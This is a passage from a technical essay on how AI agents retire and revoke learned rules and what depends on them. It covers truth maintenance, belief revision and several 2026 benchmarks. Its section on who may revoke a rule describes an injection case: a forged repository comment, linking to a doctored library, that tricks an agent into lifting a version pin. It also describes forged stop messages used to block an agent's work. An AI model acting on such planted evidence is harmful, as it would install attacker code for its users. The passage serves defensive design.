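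TrackRL can make its comparisons with little extra work because training already involves repeated attempts. An agent at work usually does a task once, but it can still use the method on a saved copy of the task. Rules with large effects need fewer comparisons. If the build always passes with the pin and always breaks without it, a handful of paired runs is enough, whereas detecting a gain of seven percentage points from a skill takes hundreds.

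### Rules the model no longer needs

A stronger model may make a rule unnecessary even though nothing in the outside world has changed. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) study how to recognise this. Several published methods retire a skill when its gain (the score with the skill minus the score without it) is near zero. But the gain is also near zero when the model fails with and without the skill.

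In an evaluation of 49 public programming skills, 39 did not improve the agent's pass rate. For 24 of these, the agent passed everything with or without the skill. For the other 15, it passed at the same imperfect rate with or without the skill. A rule based only on gain treats the two groups alike, although the tasks in the second group may need better skills.

The proposed alternative uses only the model's score without the skill. If the model scores at least 0.8 out of 1 on the parts of a task that test the skill's content, the library retires the skill for that model. A high score might just mean that the task was easy, so it counts only if at least one other model improves with the skill on the same task. Only 52.6% of the tasks with high scores passed this check.

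With Qwen3.6-27B, the rules retired these shares of two groups of skills:

| Retire the skill when | Model fails with and without the skill | Model succeeds with and without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Gain is zero or negative | 53.4% | 45.4% |
| Gain is within 0.10 of zero | 57.5% | 61.3% |
| Score without the skill is at least 0.8 | 0% | 77.1% |

The 0% is true by definition, because the first group consists of skills where the model scored below 0.4 unaided. A fairer test uses one task to sort the skills into groups and another to decide which to retire. In that test, the rule based on the unaided score wrongly retired 14% of the first group, compared with 45% for the rule that retires skills with a gain within 0.10 of zero.

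If the test task represents all of a skill's future uses, removing the skill when it shows no gain loses nothing, whatever the reason. But a skill that fails to help on one task may help on another. Removing it also leads the library's maintainers to believe that the model already has the ability, so they have no reason to repair the skill.

One test task is a weak basis for retiring a skill, because even the better rule is not very consistent from one task to another. Wang and colleagues measured how often two tasks for the same skill led to the same decision, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.42 for the rule based on the unaided score and 0.23 for the gain rule.

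The pin is a poor candidate for this kind of retirement, because a model can't learn what a private build script calls through general ability alone. But a model that always checks the script before upgrading could find the answer itself, so the note would save only a little time.

The results also differ between models. If an agent uses a strong model for difficult work and a cheaper one for routine jobs, the strong model may not need a rule that the cheaper one still needs. The store should therefore record each rule's status separately for each model and keep the rule's text and evidence, so that the agent can restore the rule when the model changes.

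## Revoking a rule and what was built on it

When the counterevidence has settled that a rule is wrong, or the user withdraws it, the agent revokes the rule. By then it may have written other notes that depend on it. Suppose the agent made two more notes in the first repository while the pin was in force:

- **Deployment note:** "Deploy this project on the old server image." (A server image is a ready-made copy of an operating system with its software.) The agent's only reason was that version 2 doesn't run on the new image.
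- **Test exemption:** "Skip the rendering test." The agent had two reasons for this. Version 2 fails the test, and the build server lacks the graphics card that the test needs.

Version 3.1 then restores `bundle`, and the agent revokes the pin. The reason for the deployment note is now gone, but the reason for the exemption still holds. If the agent revokes only the pin, it will keep deploying on an outdated image, and if it drops every note about version 2, it will start running a test that can't pass. To avoid both errors, it needs a record of why it made each note.

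### Recording the reasons

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a *truth maintenance system*, a program that records the reasons for each conclusion and withdraws a conclusion when none of its reasons still holds. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes the system's essential parts. Each belief, rule or procedure is a node, which is "in" if the system currently accepts it and "out" if not. A reason has the form (I, O, c), which means that conclusion c is in if every node in list I is in and every node in list O is out.

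The example has four reasons:

| Must be in (I) | Must be out (O) | Conclusion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| The build script calls `bundle` | The newest release provides `bundle` | Pin version 2 |
| Pin version 2 | – | Deploy on the old image |
| Pin version 2 | – | Skip the rendering test |
| The build server has no graphics card | – | Skip the rendering test |

The O list holds the exceptions. The pin stays in by default as long as nothing indicates that the newest release provides `bundle`. When the agent records that version 3.1 provides it, the pin and the deployment note go out. The exemption stays in because of the graphics card. The system keeps all the reasons, so if version 3.2 dropped the function again, the pin and the deployment note would return without another broken build.

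Reasons can also form a circle. Suppose the agent later adds another reason for the pin, that the old server image supports only version 2. The pin and the deployment note now support each other. If the agent only checked that each note had some reason, it would keep both even after the pin's original reason was revoked. Doyle's system would mark both notes "out", because it requires a noncircular argument for every node, starting from something that needs no further support.

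Sometimes the reasons allow more than one outcome. For example, if one note is to use server A unless B is in use, and another is to use B unless A is in use, either choice satisfies both. The system then looks for the outcome closest to its current state, but its search is approximate because an exact one takes too long.

The method can follow only recorded reasons. If the agent wrote "Deploy this project on the old server image" without linking it to the pin, the method would treat the note as a basic fact and keep it after the revocation.

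### One store for several situations

Doyle's system describes one state of affairs at a time, so an agent that moves between two repositories would have to recompute at each move which notes are "in" (currently believed). *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) avoids this by labeling every conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

Let S stand for "this project's build script calls `bundle`", L for "the newest release lacks `bundle`", and G for "this project's build server has no graphics card". The labels are:

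| Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|
| Pin version 2 | {S, L} |
| Deploy on the old image | {S, L} |
| Skip the rendering test | {S, L} or {G} |

A conclusion holds in a situation if the situation includes every assumption in at least one of the sets in the conclusion's label. The first repository starts with S, L and G, so all three conclusions hold. After version 3.1 it has only S and G, so only the exemption still holds. In the unrelated repository, where only L is true, none of the conclusions holds. The same labels therefore cover both repositories and both dates, and the agent never has to retract anything. If some assumptions turn out to contradict one another, the system records that combination and removes from the labels every set that contains it.

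The drawback is that n assumptions can form up to 2ⁿ combinations, over a million for n = 20. Labels list only the smallest sufficient sets of assumptions, which usually keeps them short. De Kleer designed the method for problems with many solutions worth exploring, and using it to find just one takes extra work. For an agent, the method makes most sense when several projects share a store.

### What minimal change leaves open

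Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson approached the problem differently in 1985. Their theory, known as AGM after their initials, ignores where beliefs came from and asks how to change a set of beliefs while losing as little as possible. Doyle summarizes its three operations. *Expansion* adds a belief, *contraction* removes one, and *revision* adds a belief while keeping the set consistent. Revision can be built from the other two:

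revise K by α = (contract K by "not α"), then add α

For example, suppose the agent believes that the build calls `bundle`, and that every build calling `bundle` fails on the newest release. It then sees the build pass on the newest release. To accept this, the agent has to give up one of its two beliefs. Neither loss is smaller than the other, so minimal change alone doesn't determine which one to give up. AGM settles such cases with an ordering called *epistemic entrenchment*, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent should be to give them up. The agent can read the call to `bundle` in the script, so it should keep that belief and give up the general claim about failing builds.

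The two theories can treat the deployment note differently. Once the pin is removed, the note to deploy on the old image still doesn't contradict the agent's other beliefs, so minimal change gives the agent no reason to drop it. Truth maintenance drops the note because its only justification depended on the pin. One way to reconcile the theories is to store only basic beliefs and derive the rest when needed. The agent would store the pin and the fact that version 2 needs the old image, and would no longer derive the deployment instruction once the pin was removed. But agents usually store the conclusion, since deriving it again takes time.

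Gärdenfors objected that keeping track of reasons requires too much computation and that people rarely remember why they believe something. Doyle replied that an entrenchment ordering detailed enough to recover the reasons would take at least as much work to update as the reasons themselves. The memory objection matters little for software, which can write its reasons down. For learned rules, truth maintenance therefore seems the better model for deciding what else to revoke when a rule is revoked, while entrenchment helps when two notes conflict and the agent can keep only one.

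### Passing a revocation along the links

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance to memories written in ordinary language. Their system links memories in a graph and gives each memory one of four states. When the agent searches for memories to answer a question about the present, the state raises or lowers each memory's score:

| State | Meaning | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
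| Active | Supports current decisions | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | Depends on something that has changed | +0.04 |
| Historical only | Mainly useful for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | −0.22 |

When new evidence arrives, PACMI works as follows:

1. A language model compares the evidence with up to six memories and labels each relation, for example as an update, a contradiction or unrelated. Fixed rules then correct some of these labels.
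2. Any memory that the evidence directly updates becomes superseded.
3. The system follows the links from that memory. A "supports" link changes the next memory to "needs verification", and a "used by" link changes it to "historical only".
4. Before the agent answers a question, another model call checks whether the question assumes something outdated. If so, the system adds the old and current facts to the prompt.

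In the example, the release notes for version 3.1 would supersede the memory that the newest release lacks `bundle`. The pin would then need verification, and the deployment decision that used it would become historical. The memory, the pin and the decision all stay in the store, so the agent can still explain in June why it used the old image in March.

The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions. The results for four of the methods were:

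| Method | About the present | With an outdated premise | About the past | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Rewriting memories in place | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| Linked notes without validity states | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the next best method. Rewriting did badly on questions about the past because it had overwritten the answers.

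Most of PACMI's advantage came from the premise check. Without it, errors on the questions with outdated premises rose from 3 to 50. Following the links mattered much less, since total errors rose only from 3 to 11 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six memories and the prompt had room for five, so the prompt usually included the new evidence anyway. Correct states might matter more in a store of several hundred notes, but nobody has tested this.

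A bigger limitation is that the benchmark supplied the links, and the competing methods didn't get the same help. Wang and colleagues say their work does not cover finding links in raw text. Every case also had the same chain of two links and the same correct final states.

PACMI moves a memory to a weaker state if any path from the superseded memory reaches it, without checking whether another reason still supports it. The test exemption would therefore need verification even though the graphics card is still missing. Here that would only cause an unnecessary quick check, but with a "used by" link the agent would treat a valid decision as history. The benchmark couldn't reveal this problem because it had no case where a memory lost one reason and kept another. Doyle's rule would fix it by changing a memory's state only when no complete reason remains.

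An agent could record a note's links when it writes the note, which is easier than reconstructing them months later. A short "because" field, such as "Deploy on the old image because the project uses version 2," would be better than linking the note to everything in the prompt, since a memory can be in the prompt without affecting the decision. The stated reason may be wrong or incomplete, but a person can check it.

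### Noticing that an old note is in doubt

A revocation can spread only after the agent notices that something it has just read bears on an old note. *STALE* tests cases where the new observation never mentions the old memory, which it calls *implicit conflicts*. They come in two types:

- In a **co-referential conflict**, both observations concern the same thing. A user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.
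- In a **propagated conflict**, a change in one thing undermines a belief about another. A user who cycles to work mentions having broken a leg.

In the pin example, release notes that list `bundle` as a function in version 3.1 would be a co-referential conflict with the belief that the newest release lacks it. A message that the company has shut down its old servers would be a propagated conflict with the deployment note.

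The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, with the two observations buried in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation. It probes each scenario in three ways, which for the pin would be:

- **State resolution:** "Does this project still need version 2?"
- **Premise resistance:** "Since we have to stay on version 2, can you write the installation guide?"
- **Implicit policy adaptation:** "Set up this project."

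When the benchmark came out in May 2026, the best existing model got 55.2% of the answers right. These scores predate many current models, so they are more useful for comparing the probes than for judging what agents can do now:

| System | Same thing: direct / premise / request | Related thing: direct / premise / request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 30% / 71% | 69% / 14% / 55% | 55.2% |
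| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 2% / 29% | 9% / 2% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 0% / 11% | 9.5% / 0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% / 1% / 23.5% | 21.5% / 0.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 91% / 78% / 32% | 89% / 75% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini almost always recognized an outdated belief about the same thing when asked directly, but it usually accepted the belief when a question assumed it. A developer who tests an agent only with direct questions would miss this failure. Users are more likely to assume that a rule still holds than to ask whether it does.

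LightMem, a memory system that stores and retrieves notes, had usually found the new evidence when it failed. It found this evidence for 77.5% of the direct and premise questions, but in those cases it still failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the premise questions. The problem began when LightMem stored the new evidence. In 60.5% of cases, the old evidence was among the three entries it recalled for comparison, but it judged only 3.3% of those old entries to need an update. Both versions stayed in the store with equal standing, and for direct questions the old one ranked first 88.2% of the time.

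CUPMem, a prototype from the same researchers, decides what to do with old memories when new evidence arrives, rather than when it answers a question. It sorts memories into fixed categories, such as location, health and routine. For each new observation, it searches the relevant category and others that the change might affect. If the user breaks a leg, for example, it also checks memories of commuting habits. A language model then decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. The "unknown" option is useful when evidence refutes a belief without supplying a new one. When a question assumes something stale, CUPMem blocks the assumption and builds the answer from active memories.

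With the same small model, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The improvement was smallest for ordinary requests, where CUPMem stayed below Gemini 3.1 Pro. CUPMem was good at rejecting old beliefs but much less reliable at planning with the new ones. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of CUPMem, which scored 80% overall and 43% on outdated premises. Their version didn't search for affected memories, so the full system might score higher on those tests.

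Leaving the old version of a fact in the prompt can do harm even when the prompt also contains the correct update. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two Qwen models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements. They told the models that a higher-numbered statement replaces an earlier conflicting one. In one condition, the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. In the other, the obsolete version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements.

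That single swap lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 100% to 44.6% and that of the newer Qwen3-14B from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases where a model answered incorrectly, it gave the obsolete answer. Part of the effect may come from the models' prior knowledge, because the current facts were invented while the obsolete ones often matched the real world. For instance, one update replaced Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The effect could be weaker for an agent's private notes about a build script, because the model would have no prior knowledge favoring the obsolete note.

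A revoked rule should stay out of the prompt unless somebody asks about the past. PACMI instead lowers the rule's search score, which is a weaker protection. For questions about the present, 34% of the memories it retrieved were stale or depended on something stale. PACMI labels these memories with their states, which presumably helps, but the model could still misread a revoked rule that a gate would have excluded.

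### Withdrawing only what has lost its support

Besides notes, an agent may have prepared actions that depend on a rule, such as a deployment scheduled for Friday. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tests whether models can suspend the right ones. Each scenario lists prepared actions, the facts and permissions they depend on, and a series of events that change those facts and permissions. After each event, the model chooses one of eight options for each action, including proceed, verify, narrow, withdraw and resume. A program computes the correct choice from the stated rules.

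Some scenarios test whether an agent understands dependencies or just stops whatever a message mentions. An action may have another source of support, like the test exemption. Several reports may be copies of one original, so they all lose their support if the original is withdrawn. Permissions can also depend on one another. If the user lets an agent deploy and the agent lets a helper upload files, the helper's permission ends when the agent's does, unless the user also gave it to the helper directly.

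Three small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made at most 6% of the required withdrawals. None of them wrongly withdrew an action that had alternative support, but only because they almost never withdrew anything. They would have scored perfectly on a test that measures only what an agent preserves.

Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, then fine-tuned the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, on decisions from 3,000 scenarios. One version learned from the original scenarios and three from an enriched set, each with a different system prompt. On types of scenario left out of the training set, the results were:

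| | No extra training | Original training | Enriched training (range of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the correct choices | 54% | 79% | 88–92% |
| Required withdrawals made | 6 of 188 | 88 of 188 | 125–161 of 188 |
| Supported actions wrongly withdrawn | 0 of 34 | 26 of 34 | 0–1 of 34 |
| Dependent permissions: action withdrawn | 0 of 55 | 13 of 55 | 26–41 of 55 |
| Independent permissions: action kept | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 6–9 of 18 |

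The original training raised agreement by 25 points, but it also taught the model to withdraw actions that still had support, which it did in 26 of 34 cases. Agreement could rise despite these errors because it covers every action at every step, and most of those decisions don't involve alternative support. Even in the scenarios built around alternative support, this model made the correct choice 84% of the time.

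No action in the original training scenarios had alternative support, so a model could get every example right by withdrawing all actions linked to a failed fact. Similarly, a model that always pins version 2 would fit a training set in which every project calls `bundle`. The prompt stated the correct rule and gave a worked example, but the training outweighed the prompt.

For the enriched set, a program tried to add a backup source of support to about a third of the scenarios, so that some failed facts no longer called for a withdrawal. It also added delegated permissions of both kinds, and cases where the model should carry out only a safe part of an action. The error with supported actions nearly disappeared. The backup sources are the likely cause, since nothing else in the enriched set gave examples of a reason surviving. But the experiment can't prove this, because each version had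 only one training run and the enrichments were all added together.

The permission results are less encouraging. The enriched versions withdrew more of the actions whose permission had ended, but they also withdrew more of the actions whose permission was independent. They seem to have become more likely to withdraw actions in general without learning to tell the two kinds apart, even though the training included both.

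Fine-tuning also damaged abilities that the training didn't cover. Some scenarios prohibit a combination of actions that are each allowed alone, and the model should then cut back the last action. A 7-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning did this in 14 of 19 cases, while the fine-tuned versions did it in 0 to 3. A developer who trains an agent to revoke rules should therefore report results for each kind of dependency separately, including kinds left out of the training.

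When the links are explicit, though, there is little reason to have a model follow them. The benchmark's program follows them perfectly, and a program could do the same for an agent's notes. Abouzahra's simulated gate checked every proposed action against the recorded state and blocked all violations, even though the model with 92% agreement proposed at least one in 30% of the scenarios. The gate had perfect information, which a real one would lack. It would be sensible for the model to suggest the links and a program to carry out the withdrawals.

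Withdrawing an action also doesn't undo its earlier effects. When the agent pinned version 2, it wrote a version limit into the project's list of dependencies, and revoking the note leaves that limit in the file. The agent, or a colleague who never saw the note, will keep installing version 2. Revoking a rule therefore requires a list of the files and settings that the agent changed because of it, so that somebody can review them. If a developer has trained the rule into the model's weights, that copy has to be removed separately.

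### Who may revoke a rule

An agent that readily gives up its rules is also easier to manipulate. Suppose an attacker comments in the first repository that version 3.1 restores `bundle` and links to a doctored copy of the library. If the agent treats the comment as counterevidence, it will revoke the pin and install the attacker's code.

Under the policy in Abouzahra's benchmark, an unverified message to stop or to revoke a permission takes effect, but an unverified message that offers new permission never does. Other unverified evidence changes nothing, and the model should report it. Treating stops and permissions differently makes sense because a needless stop usually causes only a delay, while a false permission may lead to irreversible harm.

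But it also gives anyone who can reach the agent a way to stop its work. In the benchmark, no later repair can lift a stop, so one forged message would block the affected actions for the rest of the scenario. Abouzahra acknowledges this denial-of-service risk but doesn't measure it. A milder policy would let an unverified message suspend an action briefly while the agent checks with the supposed sender.

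The asymmetry needs care when a message revokes a rule, because many learned rules are restrictions, and removing one lets the agent do more. Removing the pin lets the agent install new code, and removing the rule to back up the database before changing its structure lets it make changes that nobody can reverse. The agent should therefore judge a message by what the change would allow it to do, and apply the same verification to lifting a restriction as to granting a permission.

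What can lift a rule should depend on what the rule rests on:

| Rule | Rests on | What can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Pin version 2 | A failed build and a missing function | A check of the official release, or an instruction from the user |
| Deploy on the old image | The pin | Loss of the pin, if no other reason remains |
| Don't upgrade anything before the audit | The user's instruction | The user |
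| Never send customer data outside the company | Company policy | Whoever sets the policy |

The agent can check the pin without trusting the comment. It can take the comment as a reason to look for version 3.1 in the library's official registry, then run the build in an isolated copy of the project. If both checks succeed, the agent has its own evidence, and it no longer matters who posted the comment.

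A passing build shows that the upgrade would work, but the user's rule about the audit never depended on that. When Doyle's system finds a contradiction, it gives up only *assumptions*, which are conclusions that hold because nothing has ruled them out. It never removes a premise. An agent can therefore store what it learned from experience as assumptions and what people have forbidden as premises. If a contradiction rests on premises alone, the system leaves it in place, and the agent should ask a person.

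This protection depends on telling real instructions from forged ones. Abouzahra gives the models labels that show which messages are authentic, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the models can detect forgeries on their own. Even with the labels, the models reported forged permissions unreliably. In one set of 150 scenarios with one forged permission each, Llama-3.1-8B reported 4 of the forgeries. Qwen2.5-7B reported 143, but also 332 events that it should not have reported. All four fine-tuned versions reported none, even though about a quarter of their training examples included a report, and Abouzahra could not determine why.

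These are small models, and stronger ones may do better, but the check on authority doesn't have to rely on a model's judgement. The store can record who set each rule, and a program can block any change not requested through that person's account. An agent that believed a forged message would then still be unable to lift the rule about customer data.
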